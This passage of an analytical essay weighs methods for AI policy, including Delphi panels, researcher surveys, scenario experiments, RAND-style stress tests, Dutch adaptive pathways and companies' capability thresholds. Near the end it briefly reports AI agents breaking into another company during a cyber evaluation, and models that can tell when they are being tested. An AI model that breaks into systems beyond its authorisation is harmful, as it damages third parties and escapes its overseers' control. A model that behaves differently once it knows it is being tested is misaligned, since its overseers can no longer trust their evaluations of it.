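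Peter Goldschmidt agreed that many Delphi studies were poor but replied that bad applications don't discredit the method. Joseph Coates also defended Delphi, but he thought its main value lay in making participants examine their assumptions and see how complicated an issue is, rather than in producing a reliable consensus.

Goldschmidt's reply is fair, and the later experiments support it up to a point. Coates's defence, that Delphi is mainly a way of making experts think, implies that a minister should read their reasons and pay little attention to the final number, which is the part most likely to reach her. Organisers can easily address Sackman's worry about artificial consensus by publishing the answers from every round, along with the reasons people gave for changing them. If most of those who changed their answers gave no reason beyond the group's median, the agreement is worth very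 little.

### Two Delphi panels on AI

Experts can still disagree after several rounds of a panel. In late 2025, researchers at MIT and their partners questioned 272 experts from 37 countries about 24 kinds of AI risk over three rounds. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* reports that the experts judged 18 of the 24 more than 10 per cent likely to cause a catastrophe by 2030. But when they named their three greatest concerns, even the most popular answer, weapons and cyberattacks, got only 26.8 per cent.

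The definition of catastrophe covers more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy, so a very expensive software failure would count alongside a pandemic. If 18 risks each had a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 and were independent, the chance of at least one would be about 85 per cent. The risks overlap, so the panel's answers don't imply a figure that high, but a reader who sees only "more than 10 per cent" could easily miss how much the panel expects to go wrong. Some of these forecasts will be fairly easy to check in 2030, unlike dates for human-level AI.

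Gruetzemacher and colleagues used Delphi to ask how people should forecast AI progress. They invited 32 experts, of whom 15 took part and 12 finished. The experts first wrote down which questions and methods researchers should prioritize. Four facilitators merged similar suggestions and sent the list back for comment. The experts then rated each item from 1 to 5 for importance and feasibility.

The panel favoured using a wide variety of methods. The experts thought statistical methods, such as extending trends, were more promising than those based on judgement, but that judgement could usefully supplement them. Their highest-priority questions included how to check forecasts that have only partly come due, how to make forecasts useful for action, and how good the available measures of AI performance are.

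The result is a reasonable agenda for research but weak evidence about which methods work, because the experts gave opinions about the methods and nobody tested them on the same questions. The organisers also looked mainly for people with experience in economics or forecasting, and invited only two with substantial experience of foresight, so a preference for statistics isn't surprising. With 12 raters, one person changing a 3 to a 5 raises an average by 0.17. The experts saw one another's suggestions but didn't revise their ratings after seeing the group's, so the study lacked the step that had helped in the laboratory experiments. It also listed topics roughly in order of the interest the facilitators thought they had attracted, which may have encouraged people to rate the topics near the top more highly.

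### Range, movement and disagreement

Surveys are much better evidence of what researchers think than of what will happen. In the 2016 survey, about 12 per cent of participants thought an argument for an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, was quite likely to be broadly correct. About 26 per cent thought this quite unlikely, and the rest were spread fairly evenly in between. In the 2024 round, 34 per cent of researchers said they would be most optimistic if AI developed faster than it was then, 29 per cent if it kept its current pace and 34 per cent if it developed more slowly. A claim that "the experts" want to slow down, or to speed up, therefore does not describe most of them.

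Changes between rounds are more trustworthy than the dates themselves, because a question that biases the dates will probably bias them the same way every time. Since 2022, the date for tasks has moved 18 years earlier and the date for occupations 66 years earlier. The change from 2022 to 2023 is hard to interpret, because AI Impacts added four venues in the same year. Between 2016 and 2022, the two dates did not move in the same direction. The date for tasks hardly changed, while the date for occupations moved almost thirty years later.

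If the dates keep getting earlier, officials should allow for some of that change in their plans. Someone who expects the next survey to give 2037 has no good reason to plan around 2042. The 2024 answers were also 21 months old when AI Impacts published them, so they can't reflect anything researchers learned from the systems of 2025 and 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's monthly panel is more useful for following opinion, although its questions have had problems too.

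Surveys can also show which disagreements are worth investigating. In October 2026 the news site Cybernews polled 103 researchers, and 22.3 per cent said artificial general intelligence already existed, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. Another 3.9 per cent said nobody could ever build it. The sample is small, but the result suggests that some of the dispute about dates is about what the term means. About half of the researchers thought general intelligence would require a fundamental breakthrough, and a fifth thought it wouldn't. A government can already look for evidence on whether a breakthrough is needed, for instance by checking whether new models keep improving at tasks their developers didn't train them for.

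## Experiments on whether scenarios improve judgement

Researchers can test whether people judge better after using scenarios, but they can't score the scenarios against what happened, because scenarios aren't predictions. Few have run such tests. *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions* (Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues, 2014) reports an extensive search that found only three such experiments, all with students. Psychologists have also shown that imagining an event, or adding detail to a story about it, can make it seem more likely than it is. A minister could therefore find support in these experiments for either commissioning scenarios or avoiding them.

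### Three experiments with students

In *Multiple scenario development* (1993), Paul Schoemaker asked MBA students to forecast figures such as profit margins or market shares for strategic issues they had chosen. The students gave a best estimate and a range for each figure, and their ranges became wider after they had worked with scenarios. For example, a student who was confident that a company's market share would be between 18 and 22 per cent might have widened that range to between 12 and 28 per cent.

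A wider range is an improvement if the first range was too narrow, as people's ranges often are. But a range of 0 to 100 per cent is always right and doesn't help anyone make a decision. A wider range suggests that people are less confident, and researchers need to compare both ranges with the true figures to tell whether judgement has also improved.

In 1996 Kuhn and Sniezek found what looks like the opposite effect when they asked psychology undergraduates for forecasts fifty years ahead, on subjects such as world population and the murder rate in Chicago. Students who had used one or more scenarios were more confident in their forecasts than a control group. Phadnis and colleagues suggest that the results may differ because Schoemaker had no control group, or because his students knew more about their subject. Without a control group, we can't rule out that his students would have widened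 their ranges the second time anyway. The two results may also be compatible, because someone who widens a range can feel more confident that it contains the answer.

The third experiment was about framing bias, the tendency to choose differently when the same facts are worded differently. An official with this bias might approve a safety test that catches 90 per cent of dangerous models but reject one that misses 10 per cent. *Cognitive benefits of scenario planning* (Meissner and Wulf, 2013) reports an experiment with 252 graduate management students in which scenario planning reduced the bias. It also improved the quality of their decisions more than traditional planning tools did. However, the students rated that quality themselves, and people who have worked hard on an exercise may rate the result more highly because of their effort.

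### Experts choosing investments

Phadnis and colleagues tested scenarios on people who knew the subject. They ran day-long workshops at three American transport organisations that were considering investments in highways, railways and ports. The participants, who included company heads and government planners, were first asked to think about the next 30 years and say whether the organisation should make each investment and how sure they were.

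The researchers then assigned each expert at random to one of several scenarios, balancing the groups by type of employer. The experts read their scenario, discussed it and voted on which investments would be useful or wasteful in it. They answered the original questions again, heard from the groups with the other scenarios, and answered a third time.

Using several scenarios barely changed the experts' average confidence. At a seaport, the average was 81.1 per cent before the workshop and 81.4 per cent afterwards. Individual experts changed their recommendation, or their confidence in it, in 70 per cent of cases, but the increases and decreases in confidence cancelled out.

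The experts' answers halfway through the day are more worrying. At the port, they had by then changed their judgement in 132 cases where their group considered the investment clearly useful or clearly wasteful in its scenario. In 87 of these cases (66 per cent), they moved in the direction the scenario suggested, even though the question was about what the port should do in general. Two experts who agreed at the start of the day could therefore disagree halfway through because they had read different scenarios. The scenarios' influence may be weaker than these figures suggest, since the same experts voted on which investments counted as useful, and someone who had come to like an investment for another reason might have voted for it too.

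In the third workshop, 27 experts chose between four ways of investing in each of 13 kinds of infrastructure.

| Option | Share of choices before | Share after all scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Commit to specific projects (least flexible) | 65% | 50% |
| 2. | 15% | 15% |
| 3. | 12% | 23% |
| 4. Set aside funds for that kind of infrastructure (most flexible) | 7% | 11% |

This is a sizeable move towards flexibility. In AI policy, funding a testing institute that can change its priorities is similar to the fourth option, while writing today's computing thresholds into a licensing law is closer to the first.

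But these workshops had no control group either, because the organisations wanted real advice from everyone who came. The experts had also spent a day talking to one another, and the questionnaire stated how flexible each option was. The discussion or this information could have changed their answers even without the scenarios. The 351 choices came from only 27 people, so they provide less evidence than 351 independent choices would.

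### Scenarios or probabilities

Gong, Lempert and colleagues (2017) compared scenarios directly with forecasts in *Testing the Scenario Hypothesis*. Participants used a computer tool to explore options and had to recommend a fishery management strategy that met several objectives. According to Columbia University's project summary, also titled *Testing the Scenario Hypothesis*, the fishery was hypothetical and the tool described the uncertainty with either best-estimate probabilities or alternative scenarios.

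Both groups explored the options in similar ways, but the scenario group chose robust strategies significantly more often. Gong and colleagues attribute this largely to that group's greater focus on the worst futures.

Whether that attention helps depends on how reliable the probabilities are. With the invented losses used earlier, a cabinet that looks mainly at the worst case requires licences instead of building testing capacity. If the chance of rapid progress is 30 per cent, this choice raises the expected loss by 6.1 units. If the cabinet believes the chance is 30 per cent but it is actually 60, the choice lowers it by 9.4 units. The fishery experiment therefore supports using scenarios where nobody has reliable probabilities, but it gives officials no reason to ignore a forecast from a source with a good record.

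In the experiment reported in *Overcoming strategic persistence*, players of a business simulation had to abandon a strategy that had stopped working. Analysing several scenarios helped them do this by making them believe in a new strategy, though the effect depended on how well they had been doing before. This matters to a government that plans to start with testing and tighten the rules later, because it will have to notice when its first policy no longer fits.

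### Why a detailed story seems likely

The probability that two things both happen can't be higher than the probability that one of them does. Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, call this the conjunction rule and found that people often break it. They tested 115 professional analysts at a forecasting congress in July 1982, according to the essay *Conjunction Fallacy*. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other estimated the chance of a Russian invasion of Poland followed by the same suspension. The second group gave the higher probability, contrary to the rule.

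Each analyst saw only one statement, so none contradicted himself. The mention of Poland may have reminded the second group of a way relations could break down that the first group hadn't considered. If so, the first group's estimate was too low, and the extra detail corrected an oversight. The experiment shows that at least one group was wrong, but not which one.

People also make the mistake when they see both options. In another of Tversky and Kahneman's experiments, participants bet on sequences of colours from rolls of a die with four green faces and two red ones, for a chance to win $25. Many preferred green-red-green-red-red-red to the same sequence without the first green. The shorter sequence comes up whenever the longer one does. Starting from any given roll, the shorter one has a 0.82 per cent chance and the longer one 0.55 per cent. The extra green makes the sequence look more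 typical of a mostly green die. Participants only had to pick the better bet, so a misunderstanding of the word "probability" can't explain the result.

Imagining an event can be enough to make a person judge it more likely, according to the summary of Carroll (1978) in OpenJDM's *The Availability Heuristic*. Earlier studies had found the same effect when people explained how an event might happen. In *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, Carroll had 97 undergraduates imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning the 1976 American presidential election before it took place. His explanation is that people judge probability partly by how easily an event comes to mind. A detailed AI scenario explains its events and helps readers picture them, so it should make those events seem more likely in both ways.

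A long scenario also comes true only if every one of its steps happens. Suppose a scenario has ten steps, each with an 80 per cent chance of happening if the previous ones have. The chance of the whole scenario is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11 per cent. A reader who finds every step likely may easily conclude that the whole scenario is likely too.

| Chance of each step, given the earlier ones | 5 steps | 10 steps | 20 steps |
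|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 33% | 11% | 1% |
| 90% | 59% | 35% | 12% |
| 95% | 77% | 60% | 36% |

Sceptics can misuse this arithmetic. A story with an 11 per cent chance may have a much more probable ending, because other routes lead to it. If the story ends with AI systems doing most AI research by 2030, and all the other routes together have a 30 per cent chance, the chance of that ending is 41 per cent. Sceptics would also be wrong to multiply the steps' probabilities as though the steps were unrelated. If two events each have a 50 per cent chance, but the second has a 90 per cent chance once the first has occurred, the chance of both is 45 per cent, not 25. Steps in an AI scenario often depend on one another, since a company that has automated its programming is more likely to automate the rest of its research.

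### Several scenarios or one story

Schoemaker suggests that scenarios work by using one bias to counteract another. People tend to ignore futures that differ from the one they expect. A good story may make such a future seem likely enough to think about, through the same effect that misled the analysts in 1982.

Suppose a minister reads four scenarios, only one of which can come true, and gives each a 40 per cent chance. The total is 160 per cent, so she can tell that something is wrong and scale the figures down. If she reads only one scenario and gives it 40 per cent, she has no such check. Contrasting scenarios make the bias easier to notice, especially if she is asked to make the probabilities add up to 100 per cent, but they don't prevent it. Tversky and Kahneman also found that people break the conjunction rule much less often when they think about how many cases in a hundred would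 turn out a certain way.

The fishery experiment, the business game and the final round of the transport workshops mostly support using several contrasting scenarios to widen attention. The conjunction experiments, Carroll's study and the halfway answers at the port all count against reading one story as a forecast. However, Kuhn and Sniezek's students became more confident even after several scenarios, so a government that uses a set of scenarios should still ask participants how sure they are before and after.

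A single story can legitimately be used to find gaps in the law. Officials can read a scenario such as *AI 2027* and ask who would have the legal power to stop a release in month six. If nobody would, they have found a gap, even if they don't believe the date. However, writers can't control how people read their scenarios. Townend, Baden and colleagues (2025), in *Anticipating futures*, argue that stories help plans win acceptance, but that others can hijack the stories or change their purpose as they spread.

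A set of scenarios can also be too narrow, because what people read beforehand influences what they imagine. *There Is No Such Thing As Unbiased Scenario Planning* describes laboratory and field studies in which managers, executives and postgraduates saw real but one-sided views of the business environment before developing scenarios. The views they saw could dramatically change those scenarios. If everyone at an AI workshop has read the same briefing from an AI company, their scenarios may differ less than the organisers think. A simple check would be to give groups different briefings and compare their scenarios.

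### Recent experiments involving AI

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) tested whether reading an AI scenario changes experts' minds. Field surveyed 111 AI experts and randomly assigned each to one of four readings. One was from *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner's vivid account of rapid AI progress in the near future. Two were warnings about technology by the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Bill Joy, and the fourth was a news article that didn't mention existential risk. Before and after reading, participants rated their agreement with nine statements, such as "AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about".

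None of the readings had a significant effect. Only 87 people continued past this part of the survey, or about 22 for each reading, so the study could easily have missed a modest effect. It also measured only whether the readings changed people's views, not whether they improved them, since nobody knows the correct answers to most of the statements. Still, the result makes it less likely that one vivid passage changes specialists' views very much. One participant objected that a reading contained "no evidence, just the usual dramatic narrativization of events".

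Members of the public may be easier to influence. In *The As-If Machine*, Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used AI to help people write stories about their own lives after an imagined event. In one experiment, participants imagined waiting 14 months to see a medical specialist because of cuts to science funding. In the other, they imagined a cyberattack on satellites disrupting their daily lives. Neither experiment was about the future of AI. The system wrote an opening based on facts about the participant and suggested continuations as they typed. One comparison group read an expert's story on the same issue, and the other used the system to write about something unrelated, such as meeting a celebrity.

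The table shows the differences in standard deviations, with 1,007 participants in the first experiment and 894 in the second.

| | Against the expert's story | Against unrelated writing |
|---|---|---|
| How close the risk felt: science funding | 0.36 | 0.80 |
| How close the risk felt: satellites | 0.38 | 0.90 |
| Support for the policy: science funding | 0.16 | 0.10 (not significant) |
| Support for the policy: satellites | 0.54 | 0.67 |

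If attitudes follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.54 would move someone from the middle of the comparison group to about the 71st percentile. Imagining that the attack had already happened gave participants no evidence about how likely an attack is. We can't tell from the experiment whether their new attitudes are better or worse than their old ones. In the science experiment, people who said they knew little about the subject changed their attitudes more, while the effect on those who knew more was close to zero. Differences in expertise may therefore partly explain the contrast with Field's result.

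Ashkinaze and colleagues suggest that attitudes towards satellites changed more because the subject is less polarising, though they also measured attitudes differently in the two experiments. Either way, anyone who wants support for an AI policy can now cheaply produce a personalised scenario for every voter or legislator. Neither this study nor Field's tested whether several contrasting AI scenarios help people choose a better policy.

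### From experiments to ministers

Most of the experiments on confidence and framing used students, who had nothing at stake. The transport experts are more like ministers, but they weren't accountable for their recommendations. They were also least willing to reconsider judgements they already felt certain about. At the port, they changed 37 per cent of these after working on one scenario, compared with 71 per cent of all judgements. The difference is partly because someone who is already certain can't become more so. A minister who has publicly promised to license AI developers, or never to, may be even harder to influence.

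The experts also spent a day working through their scenarios and arguing about them with colleagues. Ministers are more likely to read a two-page summary, and nobody has shown that a summary has the same effect. If the benefit comes from working through the scenarios, most of it may go to the officials who attend the workshop.

Another limitation is that these experiments measured people's judgements within days of the scenario exercise at most, whereas an AI licensing law might take four years to pass and apply for ten. Phadnis and colleagues suggest that future research examine how long the effect lasts and whether regular use of scenarios works differently from a single workshop.

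The experiments also provide more evidence about confidence and attitudes than about the quality of decisions. Among the experiments on sets of scenarios, only the fishery and the business game compared choices with an independent standard. Both had a designer who knew the rules and could say which strategies worked, but AI policy has no such designer. Results from real organisations are also hard to interpret. A 2001 study linked scenario planning to faster growth and higher profits, but Phadnis and colleagues point out that stronger companies may be more likely to use it.

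A government could get better evidence fairly cheaply by randomly assigning a few hundred officials to read one detailed AI scenario, four contrasting ones, or a forecast with probabilities. Each official would then choose between waiting, building testing capacity and requiring licences. Analysts could score every choice against a range of futures that none of the officials had seen, and ask the officials to choose again six months later. The experiment would show which kind of briefing leads officials to policies that perform well across those futures, and whether they still favour those policies later, though it couldn't show which future will happen.

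## Stress-testing policies by simulation and revising them by trigger

A computer can run a proposed policy through thousands of simulated futures overnight, whereas a workshop can get through about four scenarios in a day. The computer can then search for the conditions under which the policy fails. Water and flood planners have used such stress tests for about twenty years, often adding rules for changing the policy when particular events occur, but the method is still mostly a proposal for AI policy.

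### How robust decision making works

The best-known version is robust decision making, which researchers at RAND developed. Lempert (2019), in *Robust Decision Making (RDM)*, describes its purpose as using computers to reach better decisions, not better predictions. It works as a loop:

1. Officials and analysts list the policies they could adopt, the uncertain facts that could affect the results, one or more models connecting the two, and the measures they will use to judge success.
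2. A computer runs each policy through thousands of futures, each with a different combination of values for the uncertain facts.
3. Officials say what counts as failure, such as a cost above some limit, and analysts look for a short description of the futures in which the policy fails. This step is called scenario discovery.
4. They amend the policy to do better in those futures, or add a rule for changing it if such a future starts to arrive.
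5. They test the amended policy in the same way, and stop when the remaining failures seem too unlikely or too expensive to prevent.

Analysts judge a description of a policy's failures by its coverage and density. Coverage is the share of all failures that fit the description. Density is the share of futures fitting the description in which the policy fails. In an invented example, a policy of relying on AI testing fails in 200 of 1,000 futures.

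| Description | Futures that fit | Failures among them | Coverage | Density |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI advances rapidly | 400 | 180 | 90% | 45% |
| AI advances rapidly and a new law takes over two years | 150 | 120 | 60% | 80% |

The broad description misses few failures, but the policy works in most of the futures that fit the description. The policy is more likely to fail in futures that fit the narrow description, but that description misses 80 failures. Analysts usually look for a compromise with only two or three conditions, so that officials can remember it.

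The analysts choose how widely to vary each uncertain fact, so a policy's failure in 20 per cent of the runs doesn't mean it has a 20 per cent chance of failing. Ranking policies by their number of failures is also open to Mogensen and Thorstad's objection that counting futures implicitly gives them equal weight. It is safer to use the counts to find where a policy is weak.

Officials consider probabilities last, and only have to judge whether the futures in the description are likely enough to justify the cost of the amendment. Ministers may agree on this judgment even if they can't agree on when human-level AI will arrive.

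### A water plan in southern California

The Inland Empire Utilities Agency supplies water to roughly 800,000 people east of Los Angeles. Its 2005 plan was to serve a growing population by using more groundwater and recycling more wastewater. Lempert and his RAND colleague David Groves tested this plan in *Identifying and Evaluating Robust Adaptive Policy Responses to Climate Change for Water Management Agencies in the American West* (2010).

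Researchers ran a water agency's plan through 200 simulated futures that differed in climate, demand, costs and the success of the agency's projects. The plan failed in 120 of them, meaning that supplying water and coping with shortages cost more than $3.75 billion in present value. Using scenario discovery, the researchers traced the high costs mainly to three conditions: a large drop in rainfall, a bigger effect of climate change on imported water than the agency expected, and less rain soaking through to the groundwater.

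Lempert and Groves then changed the plan so that the agency would monitor its balance of supply and demand, and invest more if it saw a shortage coming. This removed 72 per cent of the failures, leaving about 34 failures. They removed more than 80 per cent with a version that also expanded groundwater storage and recycling sooner, and kept water efficiency and storm-water capture in reserve.

Most of the improvement came from being able to revise the plan. However, the simulated agency invested whenever the rule required it. A real agency has to explain higher bills to its customers and may hesitate. A stress test of AI policy would be similarly optimistic if it assumed that parliament always acts on a warning.

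RAND also studied how people responded to the analysis. *Presenting Uncertainty About Climate Change to Water-Resource Managers* (Groves, Knopman and colleagues, 2008) describes workshops that presented the climate problem to the agency's managers, local officials and other interested people through ordinary scenarios, scenarios with probabilities, and robust decision making. In surveys, participants tended to find robust decision making more useful for comparing and improving plans, but harder to explain to others.

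A minister would probably have the same difficulty explaining such an analysis to parliament. The surveys also measured only participants' opinions of the methods, so they can't show that the agency made better decisions afterward. Lempert himself lists more extensive evaluation of the method's effects among the work still to do.

### Pathways in the Dutch delta

The Dutch government's Delta Programme plans flood protection and freshwater supplies for the rest of the century, and its planners expect to revise those plans as the climate changes. They use adaptive pathways, a method that Marjolijn Haasnoot, Jan Kwakkel and colleagues set out in *Dynamic Adaptive Policy Pathways* (2013). The planners draw the possible sequences of measures like a metro map. Each line is a measure, such as higher dykes, and ends at a tipping point, the amount of change beyond which the measure no longer meets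 its objective. The country has to switch to another measure before it reaches that point.

The Maeslant barrier is a pair of gates that protect Rotterdam from storm surges. Engineers designed it to cope with a sea-level rise of about 50 centimetres. Experts can agree on that limit even though they disagree about when the sea will reach it. The date still matters for deciding when to start work on a replacement, which the table assumes would take 30 years from the first studies to completion.

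| Sea-level rise per year | Years until the limit | Rise at which work must start |
|---|---|---|
| 4 mm | 125 | 38 cm |
| 10 mm | 50 | 20 cm |

If planners choose 38 centimetres as their trigger and the sea rises by 10 millimetres a year, they will have only 12 years left, and the replacement will be 18 years late. They therefore need to watch the speed of the rise as well as its level.

Some changes are also hard to detect. Extreme river floods are so rare that a trend in them can take decades to show up in the records. The Delta Programme has a group of experts who look for early signals, including in new research, so it doesn't have to wait for a clear trend in the floods themselves.

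In AI policy, the equivalent of the barrier's limit would be the level of ability at which an existing safeguard stops working. For example, voluntary testing might be adequate until a model can carry out a serious cyberattack without human help. Officials could agree on that limit while disagreeing about when a model will reach it, though a model's ability would be much harder to measure than sea level.

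### How early a trigger has to fire

A trigger is useful only if enough time remains after it to act. Let W be the time between the trigger event and the harm, D the time it takes officials to find out about the event, and L the time they need to decide, act and get results. The response is in time if

W ≥ D + L

For AI, D includes the months a company uses a model internally before telling outsiders. It also includes the gap between official assessments, so a yearly review can add as much as twelve months. Sarma and colleagues say annual assessments will be too slow if transformative capabilities emerge in the late 2020s, and recommend tracking several indicators in real time.

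If an indicator grows exponentially, a government can work out how low to set the trigger. Suppose the indicator doubles every d months, the trigger is at level T and harm begins at level H. Then

W = d × log₂(H/T)

and the response is in time if

T ≤ H / 2^((D + L)/d)

The table assumes that serious harm becomes possible at a time horizon of 160 hours, or four working weeks, a figure invented for this example. It shows the highest trigger that would leave enough time under each of METR's three estimates of how fast horizons double.

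| Time to notice and respond | 196.5-day doubling | 130.8-day doubling | 88.6-day doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 years (a new licensing law) | 55 minutes | 4 minutes | 6 seconds |
| 1 year | 44 hours | 23 hours | 9 hours |
| 3 months (a law already on the books) | 116 hours | 99 hours | 79 hours |

A government that needs four years of lead time would have had to start by the time AI's time horizon reached 55 minutes, even on the slowest trend. AI passed that level in early 2025. For a government that needs one year, the trigger would be 44 hours on the slowest trend and 23 hours on the middle one, but METR's current tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. On the fastest trend, the trigger would be 9 hours, which AI had passed by February 2026.

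An early trigger can also be too uninformative to act on. The cabinet in the earlier example starts at a 30 per cent chance of rapid progress and should switch to licensing above about 42 per cent, so one event can justify the switch only if it is at least 1.7 times as likely under rapid progress as otherwise. The ratio for a 55-minute horizon is well below that, because AI would probably have reached it even if progress had been fairly slow. A law that takes four years may therefore have no trigger that is both early enough and informative enough, in which case the cabinet has to decide on the evidence it has.

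Governments can avoid this problem by doing the slow work in advance. A parliament could pass a licensing law now that takes effect only when a minister or regulator activates it, cutting the response time from years to months. The legal scholars Christoph Winter and Charlie Bullock defend a broader version of this approach in an interview, *Scaling Laws, Radical Optionality* (2026). They want governments to build institutional capacity aggressively because transformative AI could arrive within a decade and its capabilities and risks are deeply uncertain. The extra capacity costs money, and a standby power could be abused or activated for bad reasons, but waiting for a clear signal and then starting from nothing is unlikely to work.

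### What a stress test of AI policy would need

*Tactical and operational exploratory modeling for AI*, a June 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, proposes applying these methods to AI governance. Introductory posts there had already recommended them to policy researchers. The 2026 post suggests building an open-source model that generates tens of thousands of futures, or setting up a consultancy to adapt such a model for individual think tanks. From the results, each think tank would learn where its strategy fails and which events should make it change course.

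According to the post, nobody was known to be doing this for AI governance, and existing models of AI scenarios are more illustrative than comprehensive. So there is a plan for a study, but no results that a minister could use.

The proposal rates its own tractability five stars out of five because it would apply "a tried and tested method to a new field". That seems too generous. Water planners had models of rivers and reservoirs that engineers had checked against decades of measurements. Sarma and colleagues say that nobody has a model with validated parameters linking what AI can do to its effects on society. They note that it is difficult even to predict how much a better coding system will help a software developer.

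A study of the three policies would need to model at least the following:

- how fast AI improves, including the effect of AI on AI research;
- how quickly companies, criminals and public bodies put new abilities to use;
- how developers respond to rules, for example by moving abroad or training models to do well in the official tests;
- how long governments take to notice a danger and act, and how often they raise false alarms;
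- the harm avoided, the innovation lost and the effects on workers, measured separately so that people with different values can weigh them differently.

For several of these, analysts would have to run rival models side by side, because the disagreement is about how the system works as well as which numbers to use. Thousands of runs of one model can't reveal a danger that the model leaves out. The forum post raises a related worry, that think tanks using the same model would overlook the same things and all fail at once.

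Even a very small model can be useful, though. Suppose a government starts responding when AI reaches a 16-hour horizon and, as before, harm becomes possible at 160 hours. The horizon has to grow tenfold, which takes about 3.3 doublings. The table shows how the policy performs in 20 futures with different combinations of doubling time and response time. Response time includes the time needed to notice that AI has reached the 16-hour horizon.

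| Doubling time | Warning | 6-month response | 12-month response | 18-month response | 24-month response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 10.0 months | In time | Late | Late | Late |
| 4 months | 13.3 months | In time | In time | Late | Late |
| 5 months | 16.6 months | In time | In time | Late | Late |
| 6 months | 19.9 months | In time | In time | In time | Late |
| 7 months | 23.3 months | In time | In time | In time | Late |

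The policy fails in nine futures. The description "the response takes 18 months or more" fits ten futures, including eight of the nine failures, so its coverage is 89 per cent and its density is 80 per cent. Adding "and horizons double every five months or faster" raises the density to 100 per cent but lowers the coverage to 67 per cent.

Halving the trigger to eight hours reduces the failures from nine to five. Halving every response time instead, perhaps with a standby law, reduces them to one. In this model, a government would gain more from speeding up its response than from setting an earlier trigger. The model assumes that the response works and that false alarms do no harm, so it doesn't show whether either change is worth making. A full study would have to include the chance that the response fails and the harm from false alarms.

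### Thresholds at the AI companies

AI companies already use triggers in their safety frameworks, which name the capability levels at which the companies promise extra safeguards. Events in 2026 tested how reliable those promises are.

A government can't rely on a trigger that a company can remove before its conditions are met. Anthropic had pledged to pause development if it didn't have adequate safeguards for its models, but it dropped this pledge when it rewrote its policy in February 2026. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Yet a pause is most likely to be needed in a close race, because each company is under pressure to move quickly. Anthropic may still have good reason to think that pausing while others continue would only let a less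 careful rival catch up.

Nine months later, Anthropic slowed down without a trigger. *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* (Mathur) reports that the company postponed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks and was moving more than 100 additional employees to safety and security work. The chief executive, Dario Amodei, said no incident had prompted the delay. He said he could extend it "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January" (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). That condition leaves room for good judgement, but nobody outside the company can check whether its standard for being "satisfied" changes between November and January.

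OpenAI kept its thresholds, and one of them affected a release. On 1 September, the company named GPT-6 Astra its first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity, the highest level in its framework, and two days later it began releasing the model to selected organisations (*Path to Astra*, 2026). Only a small group of testers would get the model's full cyber capabilities, according to Axios's *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

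| Event | Days before the release began |
|---|---|
| OpenAI treats an earlier model, GPT-5.3-Codex, as High in cybersecurity | 210 |
| OpenAI says it can't rule out that Astra is Critical | 27 |
| OpenAI names Astra as Critical | 2 |

OpenAI had time to prepare because it acted on the suspicion in August without waiting for the formal decision. A regulator that waited for the company to classify the model as Critical would have had two days to act. Even the 27 days after the August warning would be enough only for a body that already had the necessary staff, access and legal powers. A parliament would have needed the trigger to be the High level or something earlier.

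The Astra case is some evidence that a written threshold can change what a company does. But OpenAI chose the threshold, decided when the model had crossed it and designed the response. OpenAI might also have restricted the release without a framework, since a company has obvious reasons not to sell hacking tools to everyone.

Limits on release also can't prevent harm during testing. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation, according to an investigation METR published in August. This happened seven weeks before OpenAI classified Astra as Critical. A trigger meant to prevent this kind of accident has to apply before testing begins.

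### Buying time by slowing down

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei argues for slowing the growth of AI's abilities so that risk prevention "has time to keep up". Slower growth lengthens W in the inequality, whereas a standby law shortens L.

One company acting alone can lengthen W only by as much as its lead over the next developer, because after that the other developer creates the danger. Mathur reports Amodei's estimate that the leading American companies are often only a few months apart, and that Chinese models are generally six to twelve months behind. On those figures, a single company can gain a few months at most. All the American companies together could gain up to a year, and any longer delay would need China's agreement. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thinks making the risk very small would take many years of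 slowdown, and so probably an international agreement. If he is right about how much time safety research needs, a six-week delay makes very little difference to that research, though it might be valuable to a government that needs only a few more months to finish setting up its testing institute.

Amodei's November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, also proposes principles for legislation. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that one would require a company to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next generation, and would let a regulator extend the wait. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version. If an outside evaluation takes a month, a 14-day wait would end before the result arrived, but a wait of 60 to 90 days would leave time to act on it.

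Amodei would also let authorities stop the training or use of a model that reached a given level of ability without meeting the matching safety standards. The companies' own frameworks leave that decision to the developer. Officials would still have to measure the ability correctly, which is harder because some models can tell when they are being tested.

### Trip wires, reviews and resilience

Sarma and colleagues would use indicators to structure regular assessment and have governments reassess their plans when particular events occur. They advise against treating indicators as "trip wires" that automatically set off a response, because they think thresholds are hard to specify in advance, people will dispute what crossing one means, and the right response depends on circumstances nobody can fully foresee. They point out that AI systems have passed professional exams and other milestones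 that once seemed remarkable, and that policy didn't change dramatically after any of them.

Their caution makes sense for expensive measures. A law that automatically stopped all training at a certain test score could do a lot of damage if the test turned out to be flawed. But the history of milestones is weak evidence against automatic responses, because nobody had attached a response to passing a professional exam. That history could equally show that governments do nothing unless they have committed themselves in advance.

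A review also uses up warning time. If horizons double every four months, the 16-hour trigger gives about 13 months of warning, so a three-month review would make a 12-month response late, even though it would be in time if it started at once. A sensible compromise would make cheap and reversible steps automatic, such as giving testers more staff and earlier access to models, while officials review the evidence for expensive steps.

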